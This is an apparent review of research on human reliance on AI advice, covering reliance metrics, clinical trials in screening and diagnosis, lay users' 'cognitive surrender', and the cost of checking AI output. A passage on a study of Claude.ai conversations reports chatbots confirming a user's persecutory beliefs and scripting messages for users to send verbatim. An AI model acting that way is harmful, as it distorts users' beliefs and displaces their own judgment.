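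Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld describe two people choosing among 1,000 possible answers with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Each can always tell when the AI is right, follows it in those cases, and otherwise gives their own answer. Both rely on it almost perfectly, but Avery gets 82% right and Blake 55%.

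### Comparing a person with the best available rule

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to calculate whether reliance is appropriate in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the final answer as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and they score each choice. The score can give one point for a correct answer, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others.

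Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans. Each scan is either benign or suspicious, so exactly one of them is right each time, and the AI is right on 70. The radiologist can see how dense the breast tissue is. On the 60 fatty scans the AI is right 54 times, and on the 40 dense scans it is right 16 times, leaving her right on the other 24. With one point per correct verdict, the framework's main quantities are:

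- **Reliance level:** the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. In symbols, it is P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own first answer).
- **Rational baseline:** the best score available from following the same source every time. Following the AI scores 70 and following herself scores 30, so the baseline is 70.
- **Rational benchmark:** the best expected score for someone who knows how reliable each source is, given everything visible about the case. Here she should follow the AI on fatty scans and herself on dense ones, for a score of 54 + 24 = 78.
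- **Value of rational complementation:** the benchmark minus the baseline, or 78 − 70 = 8. This is the most that combining the two sources can add.

The best rule follows the AI in 60 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. Guo and colleagues say that someone above this level over-relies and someone below it under-relies. But a person can follow the AI at the right rate on the wrong scans, so they also calculate the best score anyone could get at her reliance level. To do this they rank the cases by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be than hers, and follow it from the top of the list until they reach her rate. This gives two kinds of loss:

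Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) ÷ value of complementation

Discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her actual score) ÷ value of complementation

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Scans on which she and the AI agree add the same amount to every score, so they affect neither loss. The table gives the expected results for four ways of using the AI.

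| Rule | Reliance level | Score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI on fatty scans only | 60% | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 70 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the AI on a random 60% | 60% | 54 | 78 | 0 | 3 |
| Follow the AI on a random 80% | 80% | 62 | 74 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A radiologist who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of (78 − 70) ÷ 8 = 1, so she gives up everything she could have gained by combining its judgment with hers. She has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to follow the AI every time. A second radiologist, who follows it on a random 60% of scans, gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 right. She has no reliance loss, because 60% is the ideal level, but her discrimination loss is (78 − 54) ÷ 8 = 3, or three times what combining the two judgments could have added.

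So the radiologist who always defers over-relies by definition, but gets 16 more scans right than the one whose reliance level is perfect. A high rate of deference doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational. Always following the AI would be the best rule for a radiologist who couldn't know that density affects its accuracy. If no cue is available, the benchmark falls to 70 and the value of complementation is zero, so researchers can't calculate the losses, which requires dividing by that value.

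The same people compare differently on RAIR and RSR. The best rule has an RAIR of 54 ÷ 70, or 77%, and an RSR of 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. Its 22 mistakes would count as 16 cases of underreliance and 6 of overreliance, although nobody with the same information could have expected to do better. Always following the AI gives an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while following it on a random 60% of cases gives 60% and 40%. In both cases, the two figures add up to 100%. This correctly shows that neither person distinguishes good advice from bad, but it hides the 16-point difference between their scores.

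The framework doesn't measure whether someone is losing her skill, because it calculates the benchmark from her own first answers, however good or bad they are. To detect a decline, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of those answers over time, though she may answer differently if she knows advice is coming.

### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Cases in real experiments rarely divide into two groups. Every hotel review is a different text, so there is no record of how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they assume that the frequencies in the experiment's data are the true ones. If every case is unique, this gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight about which source was right. In the radiologist's example, it would raise the benchmark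 from 78 to 100. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and test the resulting rule on data they had set aside. Their main results use the upper bound, so the exact size of the losses should be treated with caution, but they report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had given people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations of the advice did not significantly improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance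 very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, and people achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, unless it also helped them recognise its mistakes.

In Lai and Tan's (2019) study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that their own judgments could add almost nothing to it. People did worse than the AI alone under every form of assistance that Guo and colleagues analysed. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. Still, the reanalysis helped explain why showing people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting influential words. Both groups had similar reliance loss, but people who saw the accuracy figure had lower discrimination loss.

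In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others first made their own. In their original analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the right reliance level but slightly increased their discrimination loss. Making people answer first may correct how often they follow the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

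These studies were done online rather than by observing professionals at work, so they can't show which kind of loss is larger in a hospital. They show that researchers can misidentify a problem if they measure only how often people follow the AI. Guo and colleagues point to a contradiction in earlier work. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. But researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much. Both results can occur when people are poor at telling right advice from wrong.

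### What researchers usually measure

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance with objective data, and found no agreement on how to do it. Ten used the traditional definition, that people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful, which the reviewers call the dominance view.

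The same behaviour can get opposite labels. If a participant switches from a wrong answer to right advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If she and the AI make the same mistake independently, this is overreliance under the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. Percentages can also be hard to compare, because they depend on which cases are in the denominator. The reviewers define the overreliance rate as the share of *all* disagreements in which someone abandons a right answer for wrong advice. By that formula, the radiologist who always follows the AI has a rate of 30%, but her rate is 100% if only the disagreements in which she was right are counted.

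Sixteen of the studies measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. The reviewers' list of measures includes neither of Guo and colleagues' losses.

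The 22 studies are better evidence about how to measure reliance than about how much professionals over-rely. Twenty used novices, mostly recruited through online platforms, and seven used a simulated AI rather than a real one. Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A radiologist may have years of independent knowledge that help her spot an AI's mistakes, which a novice may lack. She may also face time pressure and legal responsibility that an online participant doesn't. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers rarely measure deskilling, and that most studies record one-off interactions rather than how reliance changes with experience.

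If an AI is right in most trials, people can raise their score for appropriate reliance simply by following it more, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

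### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

Observing whether people follow an AI's advice is a much better way to measure reliance than asking whether they trust it, though asking is much easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

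People can rate an assistant as unreliable and still follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. Their ratings were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice than their behaviour was. The ratings alone would have suggested that participants had learned to avoid the bad assistant.

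Trust ratings and reliance diverge partly because people usually rate the system as a whole but decide whether to rely on it in a particular case. Reliance also depends on the alternative, since a person may rate an AI as unreliable but consider her own guess even worse.

People's trust in AI may also change faster than their reliance on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that when reported trust fell, reliance didn't consistently fall by as much. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), who ran the only one of the six studies that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, found that reliance fell less than trust. Fike and colleagues suggest that people may blame a failure on temporary circumstances and so keep using the system. None of the six studies formally tested whether people's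 trust matched the system's performance, so the review is better evidence that there is a gap between trust and reliance than of what causes it. A study described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, so they may widen the gap.

Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. The highlighted words increased RAIR without affecting trust ratings.

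### Why chatbot advice is harder to score

All these measures work best when the advice is a label, such as "benign" or "suspicious". They are harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which may run to several pages. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable, and it produces an argument with six citations, one of them invented. She keeps the argument, removes the invented case and two real ones, asks for a shorter version, and reaches the opposite conclusion. She used some of the advice and rejected some of it, so her response can't be scored simply as following it or not.

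The lawyer also gave no answer of her own before the conversation began, and a researcher who asked her for one might change the questions she then asked the chatbot. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users reformulate questions, refine answers and combine parts of several replies, whereas earlier studies examined one decision about one recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot can influence how a person frames a problem as well as what she concludes. If the lawyer's first question led the chatbot to discuss only one legal doctrine, she may never consider another, and comparing her conclusion with the chatbot's recommendation would not reveal this.

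Researchers could look for signs of overreliance in how people behave. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examines actions such as copying, pasting and scrolling while people plan trips, solve quizzes and summarise articles. But copying looks the same whether or not the copied paragraph is correct, and the person may have checked it elsewhere. Chat records are similarly limited, because *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that they show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

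Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance in smaller units. A researcher could compare the user's draft with her final text, sentence by sentence, or track how much she adopts from the chatbot at each turn. In a controlled study, the researcher could also plant errors in the chatbot's answers and check which ones remain in the final text. This method is the closest to the measures for labels, because the researcher knows which statements are false. It works for invented citations, but less well for misleading emphasis or omissions.

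For tasks with no single correct answer, they suggest judging reliance by outcomes. Relying on a chatbot would be appropriate if the user achieved her goal and excessive if she didn't. This makes reliance on open-ended advice measurable, but it has the same flaw that Fok and Weld found in the definition for labels. A lawyer could follow sound advice and lose her case, or follow terrible advice and win because her opponent missed a deadline. To avoid judging her by luck, researchers would need independent experts to assess whether relying on the advice was reasonable when she received it.

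## How accurate people are with AI advice, right and wrong

Most of the experiments behind these measures recruited novices online. Trials that compare professionals' accuracy with and without AI are better evidence of how professionals perform, especially if they also report how accurate the AI is alone. If doctors improve from 75% to 82%, they may have made excellent use of an assistant that is right 80% of the time, or poor use of one that is right 95% of the time.

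### Finding cancers and polyps

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers and left radiologists with much less to read. To check whether it also let more cancers through, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which surface after a clear screening result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed only to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the results met that standard.

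Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In the AI-supported group, that is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Sensitivity therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, treats the benefit as probably genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

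MASAI compared two ways of organising screening. In one, an AI sorted scans for reading by either one or two radiologists, which reduced the workload. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers. The trial can't show how often radiologists followed the AI's advice, or how well the AI would have done without them. Specificity was equal in the two groups, which is indirect evidence that radiologists were selective about the advice they accepted. If they had accepted every false alarm, they would probably have called back more healthy women.

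Two colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews also found gains from software that alerts the endoscopist to possible growths during the examination. In one, with 685 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the first trial came mostly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre.

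The effect in routine practice looks smaller. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't. Among endoscopists who had been finding adenomas in fewer than 40% of patients, 55% of those at sites with the device later reached 40%, compared with 20% at the other sites. The comparison matters because people with unusually low scores tend to improve somewhat anyway. In a survey, 40% of endoscopists with the device thought it had made no difference to their detection rate, and half said it raised too many false alarms. A trial in German private practices found no gain, so the benefit may depend on who uses the software and how.

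None of these studies measured the AI's accuracy without a doctor. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to calculate it for one system, PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from lung-tissue slides with and without the AI, four weeks apart. They were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the AI. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, so the pathologists would have been right 97.7% of the time if they had copied every prediction.

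Copying the AI's answers would still be a poor general policy. The researchers also tried the same system on routine patients, where one of its tasks was to predict whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none.

### Diagnosing from a written case

Sánchez hypothesizes that early trials of diagnosis with language models were disappointing because checking a model's conclusion about a patient's history takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A radiologist, by contrast, can check a mark on a scan in seconds because it shows her where to look.

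In the best known of those trials, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians complex written cases and let half of them use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. With so few doctors, the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations.

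Later trials have found better results for physicians working with AI. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a second trial by Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

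*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for doctors to work with an AI. Seventy US physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion before answering. Others answered first, and the AI then compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors with ordinary resources scored 75%, those who answered first scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The preprint gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% and 90%.

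The AI's second opinion was not fully independent. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation may have been relying partly on her own answer.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases. They recruited 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

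Doctors in the AI group first answered without seeing the suggestion, and were right only 25.4% of the time. The control group was right 37.2% of the time, although the researchers had assigned doctors to the groups at random. This gap may be due to chance, or doctors who know that help is coming may try less hard on their first answer. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group exaggerates the benefit. The 20-point difference between the AI group's final accuracy and the control group's accuracy is a fairer estimate.

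Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, found a gain of about the same size. They randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals in China and elsewhere to use either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases.

The physicians using RaDaR were right 21.4 percentage points more often over five cases each, though eight of the 84 dropped out. Rare diseases are a favourable test for AI because few doctors have seen one.

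In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then again after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which the researchers report enough detail.

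| Trial | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | About a tenth |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% | Half to four-fifths |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Half |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87% | About 70% |
| Guo, Zhang and colleagues | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% | About 60% |

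The last column shows how far AI advice moved people from their own accuracy towards the AI's. In every row, people scored higher with AI than alone, and the AI alone scored highest. In Everett and colleagues' study, the difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it was small enough to be chance.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate. If that still holds, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a person adds accuracy. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2026 meta-analyses of clinicians using language models. It reports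 that assisted clinicians outperform unassisted ones on average, but that the effects vary widely and the risk of publication bias is substantial.

Trials of AI assistance also lag behind the latest models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers several of this year's models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, but the eight physicians and the AI systems worked through the simulated consultations separately. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials have used written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the facts. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask, and accuracy on a written case, whether the doctor's or the AI's, doesn't show how well the doctor would do that.

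### When the advice is wrong

AI advice can improve average accuracy and still make some judgments worse. Dratsch and colleagues tested for this directly in a mammography experiment by giving 27 radiologists grades they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at all three experience levels did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced group graded 81.3% of scans correctly with correct suggestions but only 24.8% with wrong ones. Part of that drop is the loss of the help that correct advice gave, because the figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice.

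In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was nothing to find. That is reasonable if the AI rarely misses a cancer, but it can lead readers to miss the cancers that the AI does miss.

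Training in how AI works doesn't remove the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half of them then received suggestions from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The problem isn't specific to AI, either. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount.

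In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists saw errors that CORA had made by itself. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases, an RSR of 64.6%. They did so far more often when they judged that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they judged that at least one did (8 of 23).

In 15 cases, a doctor checked the sources and still gave up a right answer, so checking them wasn't a reliable defence against wrong advice. The citations may have misled these doctors, but this is uncertain because the numbers are small and the doctors themselves rated the citations after reading CORA's answer. Someone who already finds an answer convincing is more likely to see support for it in a source.

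In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a task that people find hard. The experts judged 20 images alone and again two weeks later with an AI, which was highly accurate on only about half of them. The researchers checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because a common DNA test needs a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, following the AI. In 29, an expert corrected a mistake with the AI's help. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the assisted estimates were closer to the truth on average.

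The pathologists using PulmoFoundation did far better by the same kind of count, giving up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But they don't seem to have been much better at resisting bad advice. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had made the same mistake without the AI. The pathologists can therefore have been right beforehand in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and they gave up the right diagnosis in 12, or at least 31%. The dermatologists did so in 17 of 48, or 35%.

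So the two groups may have been about equally easy to mislead. Harm was rarer in the pathology trial mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and because its mistakes tended to fall on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. The second reason is hardly reassuring, since it means the pathologists were a weak check on the AI's mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to experiments with planted errors. Suppose a radiologist would be right on 80% of the scans that an AI gets wrong, but gives up a third of those right answers to follow the AI. If the AI is wrong on 30% of scans, as in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, she loses 80 right answers per 1,000 scans. If it is wrong on 2%, she loses about five. Researchers plant errors because at a 2% error rate a reader would meet only one in 50 scans. Their results are evidence of how people respond to an error, but much weaker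 evidence of how often a working radiologist will be misled. They could also understate the response, since people who meet an error in every third or fourth case have more reason to be wary than people who almost never meet one.

### Right advice that people reject

Wrong advice gets most of the attention, but in these trials professionals lost more accuracy by rejecting advice that was right. The kidney specialists and their colleagues were wrong at first on 178 occasions when GPT-5 had the answer. They corrected themselves on 85 and kept a wrong answer on 93. Only one of their 69 initially right answers was lost to a wrong suggestion. (The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was right too, so this isn't a measure of how well they resisted bad advice.)

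In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists gave up 17 right answers of their own, but failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where theirs was wrong. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists repeated roughly 350 of their own mistakes despite seeing the right diagnosis. Nearly all of their shortfall is reliance loss, as described in the previous section, because they would have done better just by following the AI more often.

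These counts treat all mistakes as equal, but a hospital might not. A doctor who ignores correct advice leaves the patient no worse off than without the system, whereas one who abandons a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice harms a patient she would otherwise have treated properly. Still, patients whose cancers she missed by ignoring correct advice would have little reason to care about this distinction.

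The specialists kept half of their wrong answers even after the AI gave them the right one, which counts against the idea that professionals accept AI advice without thinking. Rejecting right advice can still be reasonable if a doctor doesn't know how accurate the AI is.

### People without training

Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports three experiments on lay users by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with 1,372 participants in total. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's judgment as one's own with minimal scrutiny, rather than using it to aid one's own reasoning. Participants solved logic puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

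In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice over 90% of the time if it was right and about 80% of the time if it was wrong. Access also made them more confident, even when the chatbot was wrong.

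Some of this deference was sensible, because someone who expects to fail half of the puzzles and has found chatbots usually right has good reason to take the answer. The third experiment suggests that some of it also came from a lack of effort. When people earned 20 cents for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had been right, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they had evidently been able to spot more of the errors than they did without the payment and feedback. Since the two were introduced together, the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

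*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a dermatology experiment in which non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous and primary-care doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin diseases. Both groups generally did better with AI. The non-experts improved largely because they deferred to a good model. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The doctors mostly caught the errors and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis to compare with the AI's, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

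The two groups did different tasks, so the study can't show exactly how much of the difference comes from training. A smaller comparison within one profession points in the same direction. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from so few people.

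Zewe also reports that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. This fits both explanations of deference, because people with weak judgment gain the most from following a more accurate AI and are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people ask AI for on their own, unlike these experiments, in which researchers chose the puzzle or photograph. The team used an automated tool to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They were looking for "situational disempowerment", which they define as a person's beliefs becoming less accurate, her value judgments no longer being her own, or her actions no longer matching her values.

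The researchers distinguish disempowerment from deference. A patient who accepts a chatbot's accurate account of her illness has deferred to it but is better informed. They count a loss of skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Because they could rarely see what happened after a conversation, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

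Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Someone handed over moral judgments in 1 in 2,100 conversations and important personal actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In a typical severe case, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting her, or wrote messages for her to send word for word to a partner.

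Users mostly asked what to do or write and accepted the answer with little resistance, rather than being tricked into it. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on the advice against their own values, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations well. They had no sense that anything had gone wrong, so their experience gave them no reason to rely on the chatbot less.

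The study is limited as evidence about overreliance, mainly because it didn't measure how often users rejected bad advice or accepted good advice. It therefore can't show whether they relied on the chatbot more when it was right. The classifications are also uncertain because a language model made them, and the researchers counted it as agreeing with human raters if its rating was within one step of theirs on a four-step scale. Among conversations that users rated, the share of worrying ones rose over the year, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

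### Where reliance follows reliability

One way to compare settings is by how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. When Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists disagreed with CORA, they switched to its answer 64% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, a difference of 29 points. For the pathologists with PulmoFoundation, the difference was at most about 27 points. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles it was roughly 10, and among Schemmer and colleagues' online participants, who judged hotel reviews, it was between 2 and 8. The studies differ too much for exact comparison, but professionals working in their own field seem better at telling good advice from bad.

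This is modest evidence for the rational-trust explanation. The professionals' reliance moved in the right direction, but they still took about a third of the wrong advice they could have resisted. They did best when they could check the AI's answer, either against a diagnosis they already had in mind or by inspecting an area it had marked. They did worst when the AI's error left them nothing to inspect, as with the unmarked cancers, or came with a source that seemed to support it.

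None of these trials tested whether doctors who are told that an AI is strong on one kind of case and weak on another follow it less on the second. That test would distinguish rational trust from habit most clearly. The dermatologists and pathologists had to judge each piece of advice on its merits, which is the hardest way to decide when to rely on an AI. Doctors who knew where the AI tends to fail might do considerably better, or they might still follow it everywhere.

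## Why people check reliable systems less

The dermatologists who used CORA could read its sources before accepting an answer, but reading them took time and the answer was usually right. Anyone who uses a fairly reliable AI has to choose between checking its output and starting the next task.

### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a court ruling for an internal memo. Comparing the summary with the ruling takes her 3 minutes and catches half of all errors. An error that gets through will cost 120 minutes to put right later. On average, checking pays when

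chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss if it gets through > cost of the check.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes on average, twice the 3 minutes it takes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the check saves only 1.2 minutes, so she should skip it. The break-even error rate is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 120), or 5%.

Suppose the summary is going into a court brief instead, where an error would do damage equal to losing 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work. The break-even error rate falls to 3 ÷ (0.5 × 6,000), or 0.1%, so she should check unless the AI gets fewer than one summary in 1,000 wrong. Even with the same AI, skipping the check can be sensible for a memo but careless for a brief.

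*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI. The worker still has to fix any error she catches, so the benefit of checking is only what she saves by catching it early. Thorough checking also takes more work. A first look finds the obvious mistakes, but finding the rest may mean redoing the work or consulting an expert. In this model, a small change in conditions can abruptly change behaviour. The lawyer, for instance, would go from checking every memo to checking none if the error rate fell from 5.1% to 4.9%.

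A better AI can therefore lead to more errors in the finished work. When the AI is wrong 6% of the time, she checks, catches half of the errors, and sends out 3% of her summaries with a mistake. If an update cuts the AI's error rate to 4%, she stops checking and sends out 4% with a mistake. Her decision is still rational, because her average loss per summary, counting both her time and the errors, falls from 6.6 minutes to 4.8. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how long people check rather than whether they do, also finds that better AI leads to slightly more uncaught errors under some assumptions.

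People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they changed that trade-off.

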